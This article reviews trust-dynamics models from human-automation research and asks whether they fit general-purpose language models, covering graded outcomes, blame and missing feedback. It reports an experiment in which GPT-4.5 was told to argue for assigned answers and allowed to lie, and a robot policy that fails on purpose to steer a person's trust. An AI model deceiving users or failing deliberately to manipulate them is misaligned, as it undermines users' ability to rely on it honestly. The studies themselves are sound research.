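# Do trust models built for single-task automation fit general-purpose language models?

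## What trust-dynamics models are and what they assume

A trust-dynamics model computes how much a person trusts a machine after each use, based on their previous trust and how well the latest use went. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, developed early models of this kind in the 1990s for operators of a simulated pasteurization plant. Later researchers applied the idea to drones, search robots and decision aids. In the typical experiment, one machine does one kind of job, and the person sees how each job turns out.

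People use general-purpose language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, differently from single-task automation. The same person may ask one assistant for a letter, a tax rule and a repair to a program within an hour, and may never learn whether the tax rule was right. Researchers could use existing trust equations to predict when users will trust such an assistant too much or too little. Whether those equations are suitable depends on their assumptions, many of which held in the laboratory because the experimenters set up the experiments that way.

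### Trust, reliance, trustworthiness and calibration

Trust is a person's belief that a system will help them reach their goal when the result is uncertain and matters to them. For example, a driver with a flight to catch trusts a navigation app if they believe it will get them to the airport in time despite uncertain traffic. Reliance is what the driver does with the app's output, such as taking the exit it proposes. Trustworthiness is how well the app performs, whatever the driver believes. Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. If the app finds a fast route nine times in ten, a driver who expects about that has well-calibrated trust, and one who expects a fast route every time overtrusts the app.

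Much of this vocabulary comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They call trust an attitude rather than a belief, and argue that beliefs about a system shape the attitude, which in turn shapes an intention. Whether the person acts on that intention depends on circumstances. The difference between a belief and an attitude hardly matters for equations that reduce trust to a single number, but the difference between trust and reliance matters more. A driver may trust a navigation app but ignore it on the way home because they know the road, or doubt it but follow it anyway in a strange city. Lee and See cite a study of a navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who had more confidence in themselves, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

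### The typical experiment

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, used data from 39 people who each ran a simulated surveillance mission. Participants steered four drones with a joystick and searched the drones' images for threats, but could open only one of the two displays at a time. An automatic detector with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90% raised alerts, sometimes missing a threat or giving a false alarm. Each participant completed 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust in the drones after every trial. *Trust Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Interaction* (2024) describes a similar task with 130 participants, designed to examine how changes in trust over time relate to personal characteristics.

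A memory experiment shows the logic more clearly. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) showed 75 people a series of 150 pictures, then gave them 40 trials of picking which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, the participant first chose alone. An automated aid then recommended left or right, the participant made a final choice, and the screen showed whether it was correct. Because there were only two options, this also revealed whether the aid had been right. The participant then rated their trust on a slider from none to complete, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The 40 trials took about nine minutes on average for people tested in person.

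Both experiments produce a sequence of successes and failures, with a trust rating for each. A trust-dynamics model is meant to compute the ratings from that sequence.

### The Beta model

Guo and Yang treat trust after the $i$-th task as a quantity $t_i$ between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution. This is a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that behave like running counts of good and bad experience. When $\alpha$ is large relative to $\beta$, most of the distribution lies near 1. When both are large, the distribution is narrow. The predicted trust is its mean:

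$$t_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_i, \beta_i), \qquad \hat{t}_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i + \beta_i}$$

A success adds a fixed weight $w_s$ to $\alpha$ and leaves $\beta$ alone. A failure adds a fixed weight $w_f$ to $\beta$ and leaves $\alpha$ alone:

$$\text{success: } \alpha_i = \alpha_{i-1} + w_s \qquad\qquad \text{failure: } \beta_i = \beta_{i-1} + w_f$$

The model therefore describes a person with four numbers. The starting values $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ together represent the person's trust before any experience and how firmly they hold it, and the other two numbers are the weights. Guo and Yang estimate all four for a new user by combining that user's ratings from a short training session with the values fitted to earlier users.

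Suppose $\alpha = 4$, $\beta = 2$, $w_s = 1$ and $w_f = 2$. Trust starts at $4/6$, or 0.67. A success raises it to $5/7$, or 0.71, and a failure lowers it to $4/8$, or 0.50. If the person has ten times as much experience with the same balance, so that $\alpha = 40$ and $\beta = 20$, trust again starts at 0.67, but a success raises it only to 0.672 and a failure lowers it only to 0.645. Each event changes trust less because the same weights are added to a larger total.

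If the machine succeeds with a constant probability $r$, trust in the model approaches a fixed level as the number of tasks grows:

$$\hat{t}_\infty = \frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s + (1-r)\,w_f}$$

With equal weights, this level is $r$, so experience alone would calibrate the user perfectly. With $w_s = 1$ and $w_f = 2$, it is 0.54 for a machine that is right 70% of the time, 0.67 at 80% and 0.82 at 90%. A person who weighs failures more heavily than successes therefore ends up trusting the machine less than its record warrants, however long they use it. This reading assumes that a trust rating of 0.8 means expecting eight successes in ten.

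The final trust value depends only on how many successes and failures there were, since each adds to a total. Ten failures followed by ten successes produce the same trust as ten successes followed by ten failures. Lee and See report evidence against this from one study, in which people continued to trust and rely less on automation that began with low reliability, even after it improved.

### Three regularities and the evidence for them

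Guo and Yang designed the model to reproduce three patterns from earlier experiments. Yang and colleagues later named them continuity, negativity bias and stabilization.

Continuity means that trust changes step by step from its previous level. The evidence goes back to the pasteurization experiments, in which participants set two pumps and a heater to automatic or manual control. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which came out of this research, found that when a pump developed a fault, the effect on trust was spread over several trials rather than being immediate.

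Negativity bias means that a failure changes trust more than a success does. In the memory experiment, trust fell on average by 3.7 to 5.0 points after a wrong recommendation and rose by 1.2 to 1.9 after a correct one. The difference remained when only the recommendation varied. When the participant's first and final answers were both wrong, trust fell by 4.2 points after a wrong recommendation and rose by 1.6 after a correct one. When both answers were right, it fell by 3.7 and rose by 1.2. Earlier studies had exposed people to only one or two failures, so surprise might have explained the drop. Yang and colleagues found the asymmetry with failure rates of up to 30%.

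These numbers do not prove that $w_f$ exceeds $w_s$. In the Beta model, a failure moves trust further than a success even with equal weights, provided trust is above one half. At $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 2$, with both weights at 1, a success adds 0.05 and a failure subtracts 0.10. The asymmetry is also expected once trust has levelled off. If an aid is right four times in five, the average fall after a failure must be four times the average rise after a success for trust to stay level. The fitted parameters are better evidence for a heavier failure weight, and Guo and Yang found $w_f$ above $w_s$ for most of their participants. Final trust in the memory experiment also suggests a heavier failure weight. After the fortieth trial, average trust was 56.6 with the 70% aid, 73.8 with the 80% aid and 81.6 with the 90% aid, below the aid's reliability in each case, though forty trials may be too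 few for trust to have settled.

Stabilization means that trust levels off after repeated use of the same machine. In the surveillance data, most people's ratings fluctuated at first and then flattened. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, found a related effect with a robot that cleared bottles, a can and a wine glass from a table. The same success raised trust more early in the task than late. The Beta model produces this effect without extra assumptions, because each event adds to a running total, so later events change trust less.

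### The linear alternative

The older approach makes the new level of trust a weighted sum of the old level and the latest performance, in the simplest case $T_{t+1} = aT_t + bP_t + c$. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) gives Lee and Moray's equation for the pasteurization plant, in which trust depends on its previous value, on performance and faults in the current and previous trials, and on random noise. Chen and colleagues fitted a similar equation to ratings of their robot, with a separate slope and intercept for each kind of event, such as a safely lifted glass or a dropped one. Linear rules are easy to estimate and interpret, but they don't keep trust between 0 and 1, and a failure on the hundredth trial moves trust as far as a failure on the first would from the same level. If one coefficient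 covers the whole range of performance, good and bad results also move trust symmetrically. The model in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using one set of linear coefficients for performance above a threshold and another for performance below it, and by damping the response near the ends of the scale. Its coefficients were estimated from 51 people who supervised a simulated search for survivors. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues make the more basic objection that Lee and Moray's equation requires that particular plant's measures of performance and faults, so it may apply only to the experiment it came from.

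### Five premises for carrying the models over

Guo and Yang write that their model applies wherever a person and a robot interact repeatedly and the person can observe how the robot performs. Their example is close to what people now ask of a digital assistant. A household robot reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment, and the person goes without checking the calendar. At the doctor's office, the person learns that the doctor had moved the appointment and the robot had not updated its entry. The person's trust falls, and after many such episodes the person has a better idea of when to double-check.

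If that works for a household robot, it might work for a chatbot. Spelled out, the argument for carrying the models over needs five premises:

1. Each interaction is a success or a failure.
2. The user sees which it was.
3. There is one task, so one number is enough to describe the user's trust.
4. The system stays the same.
5. Performance drives trust, and one rating or one behaviour reveals it.

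If all five assumptions hold, the Beta model needs only the assistant's record of successes and failures and a few early ratings. The design of the original experiments guaranteed most of these assumptions, so the experiments are weak evidence about settings where the assumptions fail.

Even in the surveillance task, coding results as success or failure is a simplification. A detector can correctly flag a threat, correctly give no alarm, miss a threat, or raise a false alarm. Guo and Yang code the first two as 1 and the last two as 0. They list this two-way coding as one of their model's limitations and suggest grading results from extremely good to extremely bad.

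The experimenters could guarantee that the user saw the result because they knew the right answers and could put them on the screen. In the appointment example, the person discovers the error only on arrival, and might never have discovered a different mistake. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model needs the result immediately after each task. Williams and colleagues relax this timing requirement for supervisors who receive updates only occasionally.

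A single number can describe how much someone trusts a detector that only detects threats. Chen and colleagues also used one number for trust in their robot, covering the capabilities of the whole system, but conceded that several numbers for its different functions might describe trust more accurately. Other researchers have gone further and modelled trust as a mathematical function over tasks.

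The Beta model assumes that the system stays the same, since it treats reliability $r$ as constant. A simulated drone has little chance to improve or decay during an hour in the laboratory, and the researchers fixed its error rate in advance. Guo and Yang, and Chen and colleagues, both list the assumption of constant ability as a limitation of their work.

The last premise joins two claims. One is that performance is what changes trust. According to Lee and See, people base trust on three kinds of information: performance (what the system does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A participant who uses an unfamiliar aid for nine minutes has little except performance to go on. In the memory experiment, however, the same error affected trust differently depending on whether it did harm. Bad advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when a participant who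 had answered correctly without the aid ended up with the wrong answer, but by 3.7 points when they stuck to the right one.

The other assumption is that a single measure can capture trust. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) points out that participants in an early plant study were told to "assess the plant's performance" on four criteria, one of which was trust. This wording could have led them to tie their trust ratings more closely to performance. Behaviour is also an imperfect measure. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues note that trust and reliance generally rise together, but that the strength of the link varies widely because workload, risk and the surroundings also affect whether people use a machine.

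The equations depend on some premises more than others. The settling level requires the machine's performance to be constant, but the step-by-step update works equally well for a machine that is improving. A more basic premise is that the user perceives a result, because without one there is nothing to add to either $\alpha$ or $\beta$.

### Three senses of "fit"

Whether the old models fit a general-purpose assistant depends on which of three claims the word stands for.

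The least demanding assumption is that someone can apply the equations. This is almost always true, because they need only a string of ones and zeros and some starting values. *CRiDiT* (2026), a test bed for trust calibration in systems with AI components, derives a starting level of trust from questionnaire answers, then updates a Beta distribution with the user's decisions to accept or reject what the system offers. The equations still work, but the counts now record the user's reliance instead of the system's successes, and the calculation gives no sign of this change. A user who accepts an answer because a deadline is near raises $\alpha$ as much as one who accepts it out of conviction.

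A stronger claim is that the equations predict trust well. On the surveillance data, Guo and Yang gave their model each person's ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that, and used it to predict the rest. Its typical error (root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two models with linear updates, the Lee and Moray type and a probabilistic model called Optimo, had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but Guo and Yang had restricted both to the machine's performance history. Their own model was clearly more accurate in this comparison, though its accuracy depended on regular ratings. Its error rose from 0.059 with a rating every second trial to 0.085 with one every twenty-fifth. The comparison also left out the simplest baseline, repeating the person's last rating until the next one arrives, which might do rather well when ratings flatten out after the early trials.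 The model also fit some participants poorly. Four of the 39 reported almost no trust throughout, whatever the drones did, and the ratings of some others swung too much for the model to follow.

The most demanding claim is that the parameters keep their meaning, so that $w_f$ in a new setting is still the weight this person gives to one failure. A model can predict well without meeting this standard. In the memory experiment, correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when participants had first chosen the wrong picture and then followed the aid to the right one, and by 1.2 points when their first and final choices were both right. A success weight $w_s$ fitted to these data therefore reflects how hard the task was for the participants, as well as how readily they reward good advice. If the same people were given an easier set of pictures, the fitted $w_s$ should fall even though their disposition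 had not changed.

This may be tolerable for someone who only wants a forecast within one fixed setting, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who uses a model to decide how a machine should act. Chen and colleagues did so with a simulated version of their table-clearing robot, which had a 90% chance of dropping the wine glass. The robot first reached for the can to see whether the person would step in. If the person did not, it inferred high trust and deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the person would be likely to intervene when it reached for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy scored an average of −1.36, against −1.65 for a policy designed to maximize trust. The advantage comes from the fitted coefficients, so it would carry over to real people only if a dropped bottle lowers their trust by roughly as much as those coefficients imply.

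## When an answer is neither simply right nor simply wrong

The Beta model treats each result as a 1 or a 0. That works for a detector that either catches a threat or misses it, but it works poorly for much of what people ask of a language model. An answer can fall between right and wrong in at least four ways, and each causes a different problem for a trust equation.

### Four kinds of outcome

A *graded* outcome is good to some degree. For example, someone asks for a one-page summary of a long contract and gets a page that covers most of the important terms in slightly clumsy prose. The summary contains no specific error, but it could have been better.

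A *mixed* outcome has parts that are right and parts that are wrong. For example, an assistant might write a sound report on flood insurance with twenty references, one of them invented. Calling the report 95% right would be misleading, because the invented reference hardly matters to a reader who only wants the argument but may do great harm to a lawyer who files the report in court. The invented reference may even raise trust for a while. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) describes an experiment on a question-answering site whose answers came with zero, one or five citations. Users reported more trust when answers had citations, even random ones taken from earlier queries, and less trust when they checked the citations.

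An outcome is *ambiguous* when competent judges disagree about it. For example, a patient with moderately raised cholesterol asks an assistant whether to take a statin, and two cardiologists would give different answers. Whichever answer the assistant gives, one of them would mark it as a mistake.

In matters of *taste*, the standard is whether the user likes the answer. If a user asks for a poem and loves the result, no expert can overrule them the way an accountant could about a tax rule. People may also start with less trust in a machine on such matters. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites earlier studies in which people relied on friends rather than recommender systems for books, films and jokes, though those systems were far simpler than today's language models.

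### Scoring an answer between 0 and 1

The obvious repair is to give each outcome a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and divide it between the two counts:

$$\alpha_i = \alpha_{i-1} + w_s\,p_i, \qquad \beta_i = \beta_{i-1} + w_f\,(1-p_i)$$

When every score is exactly 1 or 0, this is the rule Guo and Yang use. Earlier, *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed splitting one experience into a good part and a bad part for online marketplaces, where a buyer can be partly satisfied with a seller.

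*TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) applied the fractional update to trust in drones. Fifteen pairs of participants searched for threats over 15 sessions, each person working with one of two drones at a time. A session covered ten locations, and $p$ was the share of them that the drone judged correctly. Fitted to each participant's ratings, the model had a typical error of 0.057 for a drone with 90% accuracy and 0.082 for one with 60%. The model also included what participants learned from their partner's ratings, and without that part the errors were 0.085 and 0.107. The update therefore works reasonably well for a batch of results. But every batch consisted of ten right-or-wrong calls of equal importance, and the screen showed participants the tally, so the study doesn't show whether people grade a single essay in the same way.

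The earlier user, with $\alpha = 4$, $\beta = 2$, $w_s = 1$ and $w_f = 2$, has a trust of 0.67. An answer with a score of 0.8 adds 0.8 to $\alpha$ and 0.4 to $\beta$, so trust becomes 4.8/7.2, which is still 0.67. This mostly good answer doesn't raise the user's trust because the shortfall of 0.2 counts double.

With this repair, the model loses information about how errors are spread across answers. Five answers that each score 0.8 add 4 to $\alpha$ and 2 to $\beta$, and so do four perfect answers and one total failure. Both leave the user with $\alpha = 8$, $\beta = 4$ and trust of 0.67. If the failure comes last, trust climbs to 0.80 before it drops, but once the counts are equal, the whole Beta distribution is the same, and so is every later prediction. Yet the user needs to edit every answer from the first assistant a little, while the second assistant's answers need checking for a total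 failure.

In *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, Jøsang and Haller (2007) objected that two-outcome models of online reputation cannot, in principle, distinguish polarised ratings from average ones. They replaced the two counts with one for each level of a rating scale, using the Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. The levels could be "failure", "mostly good" and "perfect". With their default starting values and equal weights, the predicted chance of the next answer failing is then 10% after five mostly good answers, but 24% after four perfect ones and a failure.

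This only helps while the counts stay separate. Jøsang and Haller show that when the counts are converted into a single score, ten average ratings and an even split between the worst and best ratings both give 0.5. A trust model that distinguishes these cases would need to predict more than one number, and experimenters would need to ask users for more than one, such as how often they expect a good answer and how often they expect a disaster.

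### Thresholds, severity weights and separate scores

Another reply is to keep the original equations and set a threshold. An answer counts as a success if it is good enough to use, and as a failure otherwise. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 studies of numerical predictions, which found that people care most about a prediction being almost exactly right. Each further unit of error matters less to them than the one before. Dietvorst suggests that some people may remember a forecaster's record simply as right or wrong, much as this threshold would record it. Dietvorst and Bharti had found the same diminishing sensitivity in nine studies with 4,820 participants, reported in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*. This pattern led people to favour riskier methods, which often performed worse.

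Of the two assistants above, people with this preference would rather have the one that is usually perfect. It is less clear whether they would still prefer it when a large error does real harm. Dietvorst mainly studied predictions with no consequences beyond the error itself, although the preference also influenced choices with money at stake.

The scoring rule can matter more than the equation that uses its scores. Let $e$ be the size of a flaw, from 0 for none to 1 for total failure, and suppose the slightly flawed assistant has $e = 0.2$ every time. The table shows where the same user's trust ends up, starting from 0.67.

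| Scoring rule | Score of each slightly flawed answer | Trust after five such answers |
|---|---|---|
| Any flaw makes a failure | 0 | 0.25 |
| Small flaws weigh heavily: $p = 1-\sqrt{e}$ | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Proportional: $p = 1-e$ | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Large flaws weigh heavily: $p = 1-e^2$ | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Any usable answer is a success | 1 | 0.82 |

Four perfect answers and a total failure give 0.67 under all five rules. The assistant that occasionally fails completely therefore ranks higher under the first two rules and lower under the last two. The Beta model doesn't determine which rule is right, so a researcher who picked one after seeing the ratings could make the model fit a wide range of behaviour.

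How accurate an answer needs to be also depends on its use. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of 192 users, people described adjusting their trust to the consequences of a mistake. A user might accept a rough conversion of cups to grams for a soup but reject equally rough arithmetic on a tax return.

Severity weights address this by multiplying what an outcome adds to the counts. Jøsang and Ismail let the value of a transaction set its weight, so that trivial deals would not sway a seller's reputation. If the one disaster in five has a weight of 5, it adds 10 to $\beta$ instead of 2, and trust falls to 0.40. The memory experiment supports some weighting of this kind, since bad advice lowered trust more when it led the participant to a wrong answer. However, the counts still can't distinguish one catastrophe with a weight of 5 from five ordinary failures.

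People also disagree about how severe an error is. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) sorted users' comments on chatbot errors into categories. For a biased answer, 40% of comments treated the error as minor and 19% as major. For a factual error, the shares were 18% and 9%. A severity weight would therefore have to depend on the user as well as the error.

Weights are more useful for ambiguous answers. Scoring such an answer 0.5 at full weight lowers the example user's trust from 0.67 to 0.60, even though nobody has shown that the assistant was wrong. In Jøsang and Ismail's scheme, a half-good, half-bad experience differs from an experience with no weight, which changes neither count. An answer that experts cannot agree on is arguably closer to an experience with no weight.

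The last option is to keep separate scores for separate qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and obedience to instructions, each with its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The report on flood insurance could then score well on prose and badly on references. This describes mixed outcomes best, but with four parameters per quality, researchers would have to estimate twelve numbers per person for just three qualities, using only a handful of ratings. They would also need a rule for combining the qualities into a decision. An average would be a poor choice for the lawyer, since good prose does not make up for an invented precedent.

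### Objective and subjective tasks

All of these repairs rely on users giving output of the same quality the same score in the first hour and the tenth. Whether users do so may depend on the task. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (July 2026), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan reported three experiments with a system that was right 80% of the time throughout. Participants reviewed its output in three rounds and estimated its accuracy after each.

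In the first experiment, 107 crowdworkers checked 90 images in which the system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. They all marked each image as right or wrong, and some also had to correct the boxes. The researchers told some participants that the system would learn from their feedback, although it never changed. Estimated accuracy fell from the first round to the third.

In the second experiment, the system classified 45 textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that had contributed most to each decision. Some of the 144 participants gave no feedback, some corrected the system's classifications and rated its words, and some also chose better words. Participants' estimates of the system's accuracy rose with each round. The third experiment repeated this with 94 participants from a university computer science department and varied the order of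 the passages. Estimates rose again between the first and last rounds. Differences between rounds accounted for about 2% of the variation in estimates for faces, and for 17% and 5% in the two text experiments.

Honeycutt and colleagues think that subjectivity explains the contrast. A face is either in the box or it isn't, so every error is easy to see. Which five words best identify a passage is partly a matter of opinion, and participants may gradually have come to agree with the system's choices. If so, the score $p$ that a person gives to the same output rises with use, and in a model with a fixed scoring rule this rise would look like an improvement in the system's performance.

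The experiments can't establish this because they did not vary subjectivity by itself. The text task also came with explanations, and its classifications were as objective as those in the face task. Participants' initial expectations could also explain the results. If they had expected more than 80% accuracy from a face detector and less from a text classifier, the ordinary Beta model with right-or-wrong outcomes would produce a fall for the face detector and a rise for the text classifier. Participants gave their first estimate only after the first round, and asking for one beforehand would help separate the two explanations.

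The results for trust are weaker than those for perceived accuracy. The paper's abstract states that giving feedback on the objective task lowered trust, but the groups in the 2026 experiments did not differ significantly on the trust questionnaire. Participants who corrected the boxes did believe that the system had changed more for the worse. The evidence for lower trust comes from an earlier study with 153 participants, *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), in which people who corrected the boxes trusted the system less than people who only judged the images. The first 2026 experiment reused some of those data, so it is not an independent check.

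### What novices judged in a chatbot's charts

Even a user with steady standards may judge an answer on different qualities than an expert would. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people without training in data visualisation to make charts with ChatGPT. Each completed three tasks with data on films or cars, such as showing a film investor which genres usually perform better. Three of the researchers, all experienced in visualisation design, then examined the 178 charts from the 60 sessions.

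They judged 22 charts unusable and another 20 hard to use. The charts averaged 1.89 design flaws, most often missing units, labels that did not suit the data, or axes that did not show the full range. Participants nevertheless rated their confidence at 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.93. In interviews, their main reasons for trust were that ChatGPT had done what they asked and that the charts looked clear. One participant, whose charts averaged 2.4 flaws, called a chart "very understandable, clear and easy to understand". Participants tried to verify the data only three times, and they wrote down 11 false conclusions, 10 of them from charts with design problems.

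These users were scoring the answers, but on how well they followed instructions and how they looked. A trust model therefore needs two scores, while the drone experiments needed only one. The user's own score has to serve as $p$ to predict trust, and an independent score of the chart's quality is needed to assess whether that trust is well calibrated. The two scores match when the screen shows the correct answer, or when a poem only has to please its reader. They can differ for a chart, because a novice may not know the standards it should meet. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a similar gap with flawed reasoning, where people who missed the flaw reported about as much trust as people who read sound reasoning.

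The study is small, its participants were between 18 and 30, and it did not measure how each flaw changed each person's trust. The number of flaws also depends on the model. Lee and colleagues gave the same 60 opening prompts to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose charts averaged 0.72 and 1.05 flaws, compared with 2.47 for ChatGPT's. Stronger models will probably make fewer such mistakes, but users won't necessarily get better at spotting the rest.

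Two participants got almost identical line charts of film budgets and earnings over the years from ChatGPT, but the trends were opposite. ChatGPT had averaged each year's figures in one chart and added them up in the other. Neither chart contained a mistake that a better model could simply remove, because an investor interested in the typical film needs the average, while someone studying the size of the industry needs the total. An expert who didn't know the purpose could not say which chart deserved the higher score.

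### When the prompt helped cause the result

A chatbot's success rate depends partly on the user, and some of the bad charts began with a bad request. Thirteen of the 20 participants wrote at least one faulty or ambiguous prompt. One kind asked for an impossible colour scheme, with a different colour for each of 700 items. All the unusable charts came from the 37 sessions in which participants specified or questioned design choices, and none from the 23 in which they left those choices to ChatGPT. This is only an association, but it suggests a difference from the drone experiments, where the operator's skill had no effect on how often the detector was right.

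Users do not agree on whom to blame. In *Who's Sorry Now*, the user's own input was blamed in about 12% of comments on factual errors, 10% of those on biased answers and 4% of those on hallucinations. When participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) judged scenarios in which an AI behaved badly, the more experienced users often blamed the human's poor prompting, while others held the programmer responsible. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) found that users divided responsibility for manipulative chatbot behaviour among the company, the model and themselves.

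*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) summarises a psychological account in which blame for an unintended result depends on who had the duty and the capacity to prevent it. By that standard, a faulty prompt does not fully excuse an assistant that could have pointed out the fault. In the chart study, ChatGPT recognised a problem in only 8 of the 32 faulty or ambiguous prompts, and in two of those eight it still followed the infeasible instructions and failed.

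The Beta model can represent shared blame if a bad outcome adds $w_f\,q\,(1-p)$ to $\beta$, where $q$ is the share of the blame that the user assigns to the assistant. After a total failure, the example user's trust falls from 0.67 to 0.50 if they blame only the assistant, and to 0.57 if they take half the blame themselves. However, researchers can estimate only the product of $w_f$ and $q$ from trust ratings. A forgiving user with $w_f = 1$ who blames the assistant entirely gives the same ratings as an unforgiving one with $w_f = 2$ who accepts half the blame, but the two will react differently when a failure is plainly the assistant's fault. To tell them apart, researchers could ask after each failure who was responsible, or give participants ready-made prompts, which would leave them little reason to blame themselves.

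## When the user never learns whether the answer was right

People can assign blame for a bad answer only if they know it was bad. Participants in the drone and memory experiments saw each failure on a screen, but someone who asks an assistant about a tax rule may never learn that the answer was wrong.

### Four kinds of feedback

Feedback is information from outside the system that shows the user whether the system's output was correct. It can be immediate, delayed, confounded or absent. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that immediate and clear feedback may be the exception in ordinary use.

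A programmer who tries a suggested fix sees within seconds whether the program runs or crashes. This case comes closest to the original experiments, though a program that runs can still be wrong.

Someone who takes an assistant's advice on pension contributions gets *delayed* feedback, perhaps after twenty years. In principle the Beta model can handle this, since its counts come out the same whatever the order of events. But if the user has meanwhile counted the advice as a success, the model must subtract that success from $\alpha$ as well as add the failure to $\beta$, and Guo and Yang's update has no step for subtracting a success. For the example user with $\alpha = 4$, $\beta = 2$, $w_s = 1$ and $w_f = 2$, this correction would lower trust from 0.67 to 3/7, or 0.43, whereas an ordinary failure would lower it to 0.50.

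*Confounded* feedback has several possible causes. A job applicant who sends a letter written by an assistant and gets no interview can't tell whether the letter was poor or the other candidates were better. A careful user would count the rejection less heavily against the assistant, as with shared blame, but can't tell how much less.

Feedback is *absent* when the user never learns whether the answer was right, for example when an assistant explains why a friend has stopped calling and the user never asks the friend. Sometimes the decision itself prevents anyone from finding out. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of a college that rejects a student and so never sees how that student would have done.

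Without feedback, a user might leave both counts unchanged, and trust would stay where it was. Or they might judge the answer themselves and count that judgement as the outcome, so trust would depend on how good the answers seem.

### Persuasion with and without feedback

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on whether people learn to rely less on an assistant that keeps giving them wrong answers. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and stated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard enough that participants in the first two experiments got 49% right, about the same as guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered them again.

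In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model. The researchers instructed it to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, which established its track record, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time (helpful), half the time (mixed) or never (unhelpful). In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

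The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 students in the second did not. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about. In the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made persuasion harder by choosing as the fifth question the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. Some participants saw only a one-line hint naming an answer instead of having a conversation. In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant whom the researchers had asked to play the advisor. Everyone received feedback, and no advisor had an entirely unhelpful record.

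The table shows the share of participants who adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure participants | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: unsure participants | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: confident participants, conversation | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: confident participants, conversation | no | 38% | – | 48% |
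| 3: confident participants, hint only | yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: confident participants, hint only | no | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human advisor | yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The assistant's record made a large difference to its persuasiveness when participants received feedback, but without feedback, four wrong answers in a row had no measurable effect. The first two experiments took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in other ways, but random assignment in the third removes that doubt. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment is not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts the true difference between a 30-point advantage for the unhelpful assistant and a 10-point advantage for the helpful one. This range excludes an effect close to the 46 points seen with feedback, but a small effect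 is still possible.

The Beta model can reproduce this pattern if participants count every answer as a success unless someone tells them it was wrong. Starting from 0.67, the example user's trust would rise to 0.80 after four visible successes and fall to 0.29 after four visible failures. Without feedback, it would rise to 0.80 whether the four answers were right or wrong.

Reliance was high from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected participants to be wary at first and to warm to an assistant that proved helpful. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it in the first conversation. After four correct answers it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. An unplanned comparison that better matched how often the advisor was right found a rise from 74% to 90%, though the rise was only marginally significant against another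 baseline. In the Beta model, high initial trust means an $\alpha_0$ much larger than $\beta_0$, which leaves little room for good experience to raise trust and much more for bad experience to lower it.

Human advisors were less persuasive than GPT-5. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the human advisor's answer 65% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-5. Although participants received the same feedback about both, a helpful record did little to make human advisors more persuasive, perhaps because many of them did not know why their assigned answer was right. When defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One said, for example, that helium lets a balloon "defy gravity". If poor explanations did cancel advisors' credit for correct answers, $w_s$ depends on how an advisor argues as well as on whether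 feedback confirms the answer.

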